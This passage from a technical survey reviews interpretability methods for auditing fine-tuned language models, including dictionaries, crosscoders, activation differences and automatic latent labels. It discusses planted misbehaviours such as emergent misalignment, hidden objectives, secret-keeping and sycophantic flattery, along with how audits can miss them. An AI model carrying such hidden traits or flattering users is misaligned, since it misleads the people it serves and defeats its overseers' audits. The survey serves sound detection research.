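Here $u$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $p$. If no other latent responds, the politeness latent's activation rises by 1, and the remaining three quarters of the new activity, measured by squared length, goes into the reconstruction error. The auditor sees a somewhat more polite model. If the politeness latent is otherwise inactive and needs a score of 1.2 to fire, it stays inactive and the auditor sees nothing.

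An old dictionary works better if the trait uses directions the original model already had. This seems to happen in emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated requests. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) cites evidence that directions present both before and after fine-tuning can control this behaviour, and that fine-tuning makes them activate reliably. In such cases, an auditor can look for latents in the old dictionary that fire more often or more strongly than before.

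Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether directions computed before fine-tuning can reveal misbehaviour a model learns during it. They computed seven directions for each model, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction was the difference between the model's average activations under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to do the opposite. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction. A statistical predictor, fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs with known outcomes, estimated the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements.

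The researchers counted a checkpoint (a saved stage of training) as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. The best predictor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints from three new datasets (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. For comparison, the researchers trained a 256-latent dictionary on each original model. Predictors using these latents missed 31.8% to 41.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

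So directions from before fine-tuning can reflect a change that came later. The comparison is much weaker evidence about dictionaries in general. The activations had 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, so 256 latents couldn't cover even one direction per dimension, and public dictionaries are usually at least 60 times as wide as this one. Nghiem and colleagues also encoded the average shift in activations, although the encoder had been trained on the activations themselves. The earlier experiment with steering vectors showed how badly an encoder can handle unusual inputs.

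Much of the advantage came from choosing relevant directions. When Nghiem and colleagues used seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humour and formality, the same type of predictor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. An auditor who doesn't know what the model has learned can't be sure of choosing relevant directions. The method also needs a clean starting model, since predictors fitted on runs from clean models failed on runs that began with a misaligned one.

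### Training a new dictionary

A dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model can give the new direction its own latent if the training text brings out the trait often enough. However, it is hard to tell which latents are due to fine-tuning. Paulo and Belrose found that even a different random seed changes many latents, so thousands could lack a counterpart in the old dictionary even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

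One solution is to train a new dictionary starting from the old one's weights, so that the auditor can compare each latent with its earlier version. Naghashyar and colleagues did this for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to answer questions about images. After the same amount of training, the adapted dictionaries had an average fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.032, compared with 0.050 for dictionaries that started from random weights. With text tokens alone, the adapted dictionaries reached 0.005.

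They then looked for latents that responded to images and whose decoder directions had turned more than most. About 5% of all latents met both conditions, and some of these now responded to questions about where objects were. An auditor who kept the old labels would misread these latents. In the flattering model, a latent once labelled "book reviews" might shift towards representing praise but keep its label.

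A latent's direction can also change because the new training text differs from the old, even if the model hasn't changed. To separate the two causes, the auditor can continue training a second copy of the old dictionary on the original model's activations for the new text. Changes that appear in both copies probably come from the text.

A new dictionary can also hide a change that affects every token equally, by including it in the decoder's constant term. The old dictionary's constant term doesn't include the change, so it would appear in the old dictionary's latents or error. An auditor who has both dictionaries should compare their constant terms too.

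A better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful dictionary, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to tell AI-written text from human writing, adapted Gemma Scope dictionaries to either the original model or the detector, and trained simple classifiers on the latents. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100) for the English part of a public dataset. The familiar texts resemble the training data, and the unfamiliar ones come from a separate test set.

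| What the classifier used | Variance unexplained | F1 on familiar texts | F1 on unfamiliar texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, public dictionary | Not given | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Original model, adapted dictionary | 11% to 15% | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Detector, adapted dictionary | 3% to 5% | 97.5 | 76.1 |
| Detector's own output, no dictionary | – | 98.0 | 75.2 |

The detector's dictionary left far less of the variance unexplained than the other two and did best on familiar texts, but it did much worse than they did on unfamiliar ones. The detector itself did just as badly (last row), which suggests that the dictionary didn't cause the poor result. The detector's activations may also have been easier to reconstruct, since in the deepest layer tested its dictionary used about 7 latents per token, compared with 74 for the original model's.

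The original model's dictionary is the better choice for detecting AI text, but the third row is more encouraging for an auditor who wants to know what the detector has learned, because the classifier reproduced the detector's weakness as well as its strength. However, Dugan and colleagues didn't study a trait such as flattery, and they fine-tuned the model specifically to make the distinction that their classifiers then looked for.

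### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same text and gives each latent a single firing strength. Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model:

$$\hat{x}^{old} = b^{old} + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\,old}, \qquad \hat{x}^{new} = b^{new} + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\,new}$$

If a latent matters only to the fine-tuned model, its direction for the original model should shrink to nothing. An auditor can therefore look for new traits by comparing the lengths of each pair of directions:

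$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\,new}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\,old}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\,new}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\,old}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

The score is 1 if only the new model uses the latent, 0.5 if both use it equally and 0 if only the old one does. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, treated scores of 0.9 or more as specific to the new model. They found that the original crosscoder design produces many false positives, and traced them to its sparsity penalty:

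$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\,old}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\,new}\rVert\right)$$

They call the first problem complete shrinkage. Suppose both models represent praise in the same direction, at strength 0.3 in the original and 1 in the flattering model. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths at which the crosscoder reconstructs it in each. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the loss is

$$(0.3 - a)^2 + (1 - b)^2 + 0.6\,(a + b)$$

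This is lowest at $a = 0$ and $b = 0.7$. The original model's praise direction disappears from the dictionary, although that model still represents praise, and $\Delta$ is 1. The auditor would conclude that fine-tuning had created a feature when it had only strengthened one. Without the penalty, the minimum is at $a = 0.3$ and $b = 1$, and $\Delta$ is 0.85.

The second problem is latent decoupling. If both models represent praise at strength 1, the penalty for one shared latent is $1 + 1 = 2$ before multiplying by $\lambda$. Using a separate latent for each model gives the same penalty and reconstructs the activations equally well. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent, the crosscoder may present one common feature as two model-specific ones.

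Minder and colleagues detect both problems by checking whether a supposedly new latent also helps explain the original model's activations. For each model, they find the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the activations, then divide the original model's multiple by the new model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. They repeat the calculation on the reconstruction errors to detect shrinkage and on the reconstructions to detect decoupling.

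Researchers trained crosscoders on one layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original crosscoder design labelled 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, but most failed tests of whether they really were. Most of the chat-specific latents from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK has no penalty on the length of decoder vectors, so it doesn't push weak directions to zero. It also limits how many latents can fire at once, so two latents for the same feature use two of the available slots, where a shared latent would use one.

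The difference also appeared in the models' behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the original design, a high $\Delta$ didn't identify the latents that mattered most.

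BatchTopK still leaves much of the change unexplained. Using all its latents closed 78% of the gap in the first nine tokens but only 59% over full responses, where the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than its reconstruction did. A trait that develops over a long reply could therefore be largely missing from the latents. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different situations.

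BatchTopK crosscoders can also miss narrow traits. Most of what the two models represent is shared, so shared latents reduce the loss far more than a latent for a rare difference does, and they take nearly all the available places. Kassem and colleagues changed the design to counter this. They reserved 80% of the latents for differences, with a separate limit on how many could fire, and added a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations from those latents alone:

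$$\left\lVert (x^{new} - x^{old}) - \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{reserved}} f_j\,(d_j^{\,new} - d_j^{\,old}) \right\rVert^2$$

The researchers also added responses written by each model to the training text, and had both models read them, so that the text would contain more signs of the fine-tuning. They tested the design on ten model organisms with planted behaviours such as false beliefs, emergent misalignment and hiding a secret word. For each, they examined only the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. In all ten, the new design found latents that changed the planted behaviour when strengthened or weakened. Older crosscoder designs found none with comparable effects.

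By default, the training text included the data used to fine-tune the model, which an outside auditor may not have. Kassem and colleagues report similar results without that data.

### A shared dictionary and what it leaves out

Wu and Che separate common features from unusual ones with two dictionaries. The first, the reference atlas, has 65,536 latents trained jointly on four published models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. To audit another model, they give the same text to the four reference models and encode their activations as a list of latent strengths, $z$. They then fit a table of decoder directions, $D$, that predicts the audited model's activations $x$ from $z$ as well as possible on neutral text. What remains is

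$$r = x - Dz$$

They train the second dictionary on $r$. If the audited model has a feature that the reference models lack, $z$ contains little information about that feature, so it should end up in $r$. Unfamiliar traits end up in the error, which causes trouble when an auditor reuses an old dictionary, but the atlas makes use of this.

To test this, they planted three objectives in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending the epicycles of ancient astronomy, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each objective, they ranked the second dictionary's latents by how much more strongly they activated on responses showing the objective than on control responses. With three random seeds per model, the top-ranked latent was related to the planted objective in all six runs. Subtracting the directions of the top six latents during generation reduced the behaviour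 from 100% of responses to 0%, without making it appear in the controls.

On Mistral, they compared the atlas with an ordinary dictionary and a crosscoder. The best objective-related latent had an average rank of 12 in the ordinary dictionary and 9 in the crosscoder, so neither method put the objective first. But an auditor who read the top 20 latents would often have found it with either method. The comparison also had features that may have favoured the atlas:

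- The second dictionary was trained on responses written for the test. For the dessert brand on Mistral, it used about 17,000 token positions, more than half of them from responses that showed the objective. Each of the other methods used 400 million tokens. A small dictionary trained mainly on text about desserts has good reason to learn a dessert latent.
- The crosscoder compared the altered Mistral with Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing it with the original Mistral would have isolated the planted change much better, so this says little about how crosscoders do when the auditor has the model from before fine-tuning.
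- Wu and Che didn't train the other two methods on Qwen.

The test also began with two sets of prompts, one that brought out the objective and a control set that didn't. An auditor who could write both sets would already know roughly what to look for. A harder test would use general prompts and rank the latents without comparing two such sets.

The results also depend on the choice of reference models because, as Wu and Che point out, the atlas treats any mechanism shared by all of them as normal. If the four reference models also flatter their users, the first dictionary could account for most of the flattering model's praise and leave little of it in $r$. The method is therefore better suited to finding unusual loyalties than common faults such as flattery.

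### Comparing the models without a dictionary

An auditor who has both models can also compare their activations directly. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's at each of the first five token positions and averaged the differences across the texts.

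To interpret the averages, they inserted each one into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a word, and looked at which words it predicted. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top prediction was "Culinary". They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered unrelated questions, which pushed its answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning.

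An auditing agent based on GPT-5 received these clues and could also send five prompts to the two models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent without the clues did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both did much worse on the details. The agent with the clues got high grades for 30% of the organisms, and the agent without them for 1%.

Kassem and colleagues report that their crosscoder matches this method without needing an agent to question the models. But the simpler method needs no dictionary training, so an auditor with both models has good reason to try it first. However, an average over the start of ordinary web pages mainly captures changes that are always present. A hidden loyalty that affects activations only when one country comes up might barely change that average.

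A still simpler approach compares only what the models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected responses to 1,000 real user prompts from pairs of models. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of responses, then grouped and summarized them. In the other, the researchers ran the responses through a separate reader model and looked for latents in its dictionary that fired at different rates on the two models' text. That dictionary doesn't have to match the audited model, because it only has to represent differences in the text.

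The two methods predicted behaviour on new prompts about equally accurately, but the plain comparison described behaviour in more general terms. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the plain comparison found unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, while the dictionary method found more connecting words in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Only the plain comparison showed that the fine-tuned model's responses averaged 68 tokens, down from 496. For flattery, an auditor would probably get "praises the user's work" from the plain comparison and something closer to "uses more superlatives" from the dictionary.

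Neither method revealed that another model had learned to assume its user was female. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never expressed this assumption in the responses they checked. They suggest that someone with access to the model's activations might have detected it.

### Whether narrow fine-tuning makes the task too easy

Most of these successes involve models fine-tuned on a single subject or habit, and there is good evidence that this makes some traits artificially easy to find. When every training text shares a theme, a model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time, even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* describes this as a form of overfitting. The paper tested three models with planted false beliefs by replacing the part of the activation along the average difference with the original model's value. All three models then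 predicted the fine-tuning texts less well, and two predicted ordinary text better.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. Adding one ordinary text to a narrow dataset for every ten about the false belief made the traces much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grades never rose above 2 out of 5, the level for identifying the general topic. The false beliefs also became weaker, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces may have faded partly because the models learned less. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* nevertheless recommends mixing in as much unrelated text as possible when training model organisms, as long as the model still acquires the intended trait.

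The ten model organisms in the *Delta-Crosscoder* tests belong to the same four families as the 33 in that study, and Wu and Che's planted objectives are also small synthetic additions. The success rates in these tests are therefore probably higher than they would be for traits that develop during broad training. The 91% for activation differences is the most doubtful, because that method directly measures the constant shift that narrow training produces.

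Narrow training doesn't make the task easy for every method, though. The older crosscoder designs performed poorly on the same ten organisms, and a newly trained dictionary could fit a constant shift with its constant term. So it is still informative when a method fails on a narrow organism, although a method that succeeds there may not work on a realistic model.

If the developer fine-tuned the flattering model only on admiring replies, the average activation difference might reveal praise even on an unrelated web page. The model could flatter just as much without leaving this trace if those replies were a small part of a large and varied chat dataset.

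## How automatic labels go wrong

Even when a dictionary has a good latent for a trait and the latent fires at the right moments, the auditor usually sees only its label. Dictionaries have too many latents for people to label by hand, so language models write nearly all the labels and other language models check them. A wrong label is fairly easy to correct because nobody has to retrain the dictionary, but someone has to notice the error first, and the usual scores are a poor way to detect it.

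### From example texts to a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out a labelling procedure that several later projects adopted. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of general text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they took 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired, and noted how strongly it fired. They then asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe the pattern briefly. Labelling a million latents this way would cost about $200.

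These settings limit what a label can describe. General text contains few conversations in which an assistant comments on a user's draft, so the examples for a flattery latent might come mostly from book reviews. An excerpt of 32 tokens can also cut off needed context. Whether praise counts as flattery depends on how good the work is, and the work may appear hundreds of tokens earlier. Paulo and colleagues expected their method to do badly on latents that depend on longer passages. Some latents also provide few or no examples. In a dictionary with about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 30% fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired.

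The choice of example texts also affects the labels. When Paulo and colleagues used only the texts on which a latent fired most strongly, the labels were precise but often failed to cover weaker firing. When they included texts from every level of firing strength, some labels became too broad to be very informative.

### Scoring a label

To check a label, a second language model, the scorer, uses it to predict where the latent fires in other texts. There are three common tests:

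- In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.
- In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and decides which ones make the latent fire.
- In fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens where the latent fired.

A label that lists the right words but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection, so it helps to run both tests.

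Latents fire so rarely that a random sample of texts may contain no examples of a given latent firing. Zhang and Wang illustrate this with an invented latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 1 token in 10,000. A small random sample would probably contain neither, so the incomplete label "Socrates" would correctly predict that the latent never fires and get a perfect score. Testers therefore add many texts on which the latent does fire. This solves the problem but makes it easy for a broad label to score well.

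### How a broad label can score well

Suppose the auditor of the flattering model has 100,000 texts, and the praise latent fires on exactly the 100 that contain praise for the user's work. The label "positive language" fits those 100 texts and 4,900 others, while "praise for the user's poems" fits only 30 of the 100.

The auditor runs two tests. The detection test uses 50 texts on which the latent fires and 50 random texts on which it doesn't. In the generation test, a language model writes new texts to fit the label, and the auditor counts how many make the latent fire. The table assumes that the scorer applies each label perfectly and that the new texts resemble the existing ones.

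| Label | Texts it fits | Correct predictions in detection | New texts that make the latent fire | F1 on all 100,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Praise for the user's work" | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "Positive language" | 5,000 | About 98% | 2% | 0.04 |
| "Praise for the user's poems" | 30 | 65% | 100% | 0.46 |

The broad label causes only two or three mistakes in the detection test because only about 1 in 20 of the random texts contains positive language. Yet the latent does not fire on 98% of the texts that fit the label. The generation test reveals this problem but gives the narrow label a perfect score. F1 on the whole collection penalizes both labels, but it requires a prediction for every text, which would take a lot of compute for a million latents. An improvement that needs less compute is to include non-firing texts that fit the label, such as cheerful messages that don't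 praise the user.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 measures of label quality detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. They took correct labels and broadened them by randomly doubling the inputs each one covered, or narrowed them by removing about half of those inputs. A good measure should give the altered label a lower score. Correlation did this in more than 99% of cases on ordinary samples. When half of the sample was examples that activated the neuron most strongly, as is common in simulation tests, it penalized the broad labels in only 60% of cases. They also found that tests using newly written texts favour narrow labels.

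Most of the units tested were ordinary neurons and classifiers, not latents. But the measures failed mainly on units that fire rarely, and training a sparse autoencoder pushes its latents to fire rarely.

### Scores that change with the sample

A label's score also depends heavily on chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, and repeated the scoring, changing one choice at a time. They estimated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means the scores are fully consistent, and they regard anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

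| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Language model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections, which hid changes in the scores of individual latents. The ten latents with the best detection or simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance.

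The scores were inconsistent even between two collections of general web text. Some inconsistency is reasonable between collections such as computer code and encyclopedia articles, where a latent may really behave differently. Fuzzing scores also changed a good deal when only the wording of the label changed.

An auditor who hides every latent with a low score is therefore discarding latents partly at random, possibly including the praise latent. Averaging several draws helps if a single draw is somewhat informative. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, ten draws would raise the detection value for Pythia from 0.18 to about 0.69. Averaging wouldn't help with simulation, because a single draw there carries almost no information.

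Labels also tend to be slightly worse for the latents that auditors are likely to read first. Zhang and Wang gave a language model a label and three texts and asked it to rank the texts by how strongly the latent fired. Guessing would give the exact order about 17% of the time. The model got it right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest share of total activation, and 64.1% for the rest. This gap appeared in about two thirds of the dictionaries they tested.

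### Real labels that mislead

Many auditors look up labels on Neuronpedia, a public website with labels and example texts for millions of latents. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these labels with labels from its own method. A language model wrote texts to fit each label, and the researchers measured how strongly the latent fired on them.

Neuronpedia's label for latent 1943, from a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, was too broad. It described web development and programming instructions, but the latent didn't fire at all on a text about an HTML button written to fit that description. A new label named the Dart programming language and its core library. A text written from the new label made the latent fire at 135.5, compared with 80.6 for the strongest example on Neuronpedia.

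In another case, GPT-5 described latent 31936, from a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The latent did not fire on a sentence in which an analyst "checks" figures and "signs" a report, but fired strongly on a list of film titles containing the word "Hates", such as "She Hates Paris". The label included the verb's ending but left out both the particular verb and the film titles.

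A label can also describe a meaning when the latent responds to a surface pattern, such as a particular word. In another example from Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues report that latent 9706 fires on the word "has" in various contexts. Neuronpedia labeled it "phrases indicating possession or ownership", which doesn't fit a phrase like "has finished". A latent with a similar direction fires on "have", and its Neuronpedia label correctly named the word. Someone reading the two labels would have little reason to think the latents were related.

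Disagreements between labellers can reveal other errors. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) lists labels that Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote for the same latents in Gemma 3 27B. Sonnet labelled latent 4430 at layer 40 "mice", while Gemini wrote "animals in studies". If the latent also fires on experiments with rats or monkeys, Sonnet's label is too narrow. For latent 4327 at the same layer, Sonnet wrote "Olympic athletes" and Gemini wrote "Olympic athletes and comebacks". If that latent also fires on comebacks outside sport, Sonnet's label misses a second meaning. Checking either case would require more texts, including some that fit only one of the two labels.

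Finally, a label may fit only the examples on which a latent fires most strongly. Both models labelled latent 11478 at layer 31 as related to emergency preparedness, but it also fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, in English and in a Russian paraphrase. The sentence describes a crisis but has nothing to do with preparing for one. The latent may fire most strongly on text about preparedness and more weakly on text about crises in general.

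### The same meaning in another script

Karne tested whether labels that describe a meaning still hold when the same meaning appears in another language or alphabet. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and converting between them doesn't change the words. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets, along with paraphrases that native speakers checked and corrected.

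Karne selected latents that fired at the end of both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The two versions differ in language, alphabet and wording, so a latent that fires on both probably responds to the meaning. A language model then removed latents whose labels described spelling, formatting or a particular language. Karne counted how often each remaining latent failed to fire on other versions of the sentence.

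| Layer of Gemma 3 27B | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed the Serbian versions 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as they missed the English paraphrases. None of the labels, such as "political leaders", indicated that the latent works less well in Serbian, and labels from Sonnet and Gemini led to much the same results.

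The fourfold difference probably overstates the effect of language, because Karne chose latents that had already fired on the English and Russian sentences, which favours rewordings in those languages. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this bias, and it still shows a clear difference at layer 53, where the latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Karne suggests that the model saw less Serbian in training, especially in Cyrillic. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages in a large public collection.

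A manual check showed that, besides the translation problem, some labels were incomplete even in English. Karne examined 60 cases in which a latent had failed to fire on a Serbian sentence. The label described the latent's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the Serbian sentences. In the other 42%, the latent had fired on the English and Russian versions for some reason its label didn't cover. These percentages are rough because Karne did the check alone and could see which alphabet each case involved.

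The study also does not show whether another latent represented the meaning when a latent did not fire. Karne notes that a more general latent may have fired instead. A latent specific to Serbian could also have absorbed the meaning. The study tested topics such as sport and travel, using only the last token of each sentence. But if praise latents behave similarly, an auditor could find flattery in English conversations, miss it in Serbian ones, and wrongly conclude that the model flatters Serbian users less.

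### Wrong labels and noisy latents

Relabelling a latent can help only if it has a pattern to describe. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how many of the 16,384 latents in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B have one. Their tool shows an expert 20 example texts for each latent, with labels from three language models and three scores for each label. Three experts each spent about two hours judging individual latents and pairs of similar ones. A classifier then extended each expert's judgements to the rest of the dictionary.

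| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy latent with no coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Labels missed a pattern in the wording or context | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Arbitrary split between two latents | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

On these figures, most of the failures came from the dictionary, and a better labeller couldn't have fixed them.

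But each expert gave a final verdict by hand on only 85 to 106 latents, so the classifier produced nearly all the verdicts behind these percentages. To check the verdicts, one of the researchers and a language model prepared reference judgements for 233 latents. Against this reference, the experts' judgements had F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.65, while the classifier's were between 0.23 and 0.29. Many of the 233 latents were difficult cases, so the classifier may do better on typical ones. Kim and colleagues think the results are good enough to identify the main source of failure but not to diagnose individual latents reliably.

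The experts' own judgements support that main finding. Not counting arbitrary splits, each expert rejected between 21 and 31 latents by hand and called 69% to 81% of them noisy. Some of these "noisy" latents may still be useful, though. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that latents with several meanings, or with a clear effect on the model's output but no clear trigger, might deserve their own categories.

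When Kim and colleagues sorted the latents by score thresholds alone, they identified only 10% of the noisy latents and classed 58% of them as well explained. The individual experts' results, including the classifier's extensions, identified between 67% and 87% of them. The scores may have done worse because a vague label can fit many of a noisy latent's unrelated examples and still exclude most random texts.

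Even accurate labels can hide a fault that involves two latents. Latent 13143 fired on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and latent 13256 fired only on "state". Each label looked right next to its own examples. An expert who compared the two latents saw that the first seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state", an arbitrary exception. This looks like absorption, and improving either label alone would not have revealed it.

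The order in which people read the evidence also made a difference. One expert read the labels before the examples. For latent 10361, this expert looked for the idea of something "missing", found few matches and rejected the labels, but accepted them when a closer look turned up phrases such as "citation omitted". The same thing happened with two other latents. The experts who read the examples first made no such reversals. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three people, but reading the examples first takes an auditor little effort.

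### Better labels, and several for each latent

The simplest improvement is to show the labeller more informative examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses ten documents on which a latent fires and ten on which it doesn't, and tells the labeller to consider the text before the marked tokens. That instruction should make the labeller less likely to overlook context. The documents on which the latent doesn't fire should help the labeller avoid overly broad labels, especially if those documents resemble the ones on which it fires.

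He and colleagues train a language model to write labels directly from a latent's decoder direction. They first train it on existing Neuronpedia labels. The model then writes several candidate labels for each new latent, and another language model writes texts to fit each candidate. The candidate whose texts activate the latent most strongly becomes the preferred answer, and a weaker one becomes the answer to avoid. They train the model on these pairs to favor labels like the preferred ones, then repeat the process once with the improved model.

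The table shows the share of newly written texts that made the latent fire, at two layers of Gemma 2 9B and two of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Source of the label | Gemma, first layer | Gemma, second layer | Llama, first layer | Llama, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labeller | 21% | 28% | 34% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 49% | 56% | 50% |
| SAEExplainer | 46% | 55% | 58% | 52% |

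Most of the improvement over the default came from using a stronger language model in the ordinary way. Even the best labels failed about half the time. Not every failure is caused by a bad label, since a noisy latent may have no description that works.

The training reward has the same weakness as the generation test in the flattery example. It favors labels that produce strong firing but doesn't penalize them for leaving out other inputs that activate the latent. The label "film titles that include the word 'Hates'" could therefore be too narrow, even though it is clearly better than "verbs ending in '-s'". In most cases, the labels also improved on a separate test of how well they identify the inputs that activate a latent, so the method's advantage doesn't seem to come just from narrower labels.

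A latent with several meanings may need several labels. Karne cites PRISM, a method by Kopf and colleagues that gives each latent more than one description. In the flattering model, an auditor would learn much more from "book reviews; praise for the user's work" than from either phrase alone. But longer lists take more time to read, and an auditor could mistake a noisy latent's accidental matches for real meanings.

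### What triggers a latent and what it does

All the labels so far describe what makes a latent fire, but the latent may have a different effect on the model's output. The encoder direction determines when the latent fires. Its effect depends on the decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction, and on what the model's later layers do with that direction.

In an example from Paulo and colleagues, strengthening latent 157 at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation. The texts on which the latent fires have no simple description, but they are roughly those in which such a word is likely to come next. Its label had a detection score of only 0.6, so an auditor might dismiss it as noisy. Conversely, as described earlier, Zhang and Wang found that a latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives change the model's output in nearly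 the same way.

To score a description of an effect, Paulo and colleagues compare texts that the model writes with and without the change to the latent. The score is the average increase in the scorer's log probability for the description:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{changed text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

Suppose a scorer gives the label "praise" a probability of 0.05 after reading an ordinary reply and 0.20 after reading the changed one. The pair's score is $\log(0.20/0.05)$, or about 1.4. Comparisons between latents are fair only if the changes are equally strong, because a very strong change can make the model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare changes that shift the model's next-token predictions by the same average amount.

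An effect label is often closer to what an auditor wants, since a trait is a tendency to act. Suppose the flattering model has a latent that fires when the user shares a draft and makes words such as "wonderful" more likely in the reply. Its examples are all requests for feedback, so it would probably be labeled "requests for feedback". That label is accurate but suggests a topic, whereas an effect label would mention praise.

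Effect labels also have limits. Strengthening a latent shows what it can do, but the latent may rarely fire that strongly on its own. Effects can also be harder to describe than triggers. He and colleagues tested their labels at five depths in Gemma 2 9B. From 70% to 90% of the way through the model, the labels still identified what triggers the latents but described their effects steadily less well, with the worst descriptions of all five depths at 90%. Auditors therefore have good reason to want labels for both triggers and effects, and to look more closely when the two disagree.

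### Searching the labels for flattery

An auditor who suspects flattery might search the dictionary's labels for that word. The search would have to cope with most of the errors described above, as these invented cases from the flattering model show:

| What the latent fires on | Its label | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user's work | "Positive language" | Missed because the label is too broad |
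| The assistant calling the user's work "stunning" | "The word 'stunning'" | Missed because the label leaves out the context |
| Praise in general, most strongly in published reviews | "Five-star book reviews" | Missed because the label describes only the strongest examples |
| A user sharing a draft, which leads to praise | "Requests for feedback" | Missed because the label describes the trigger |
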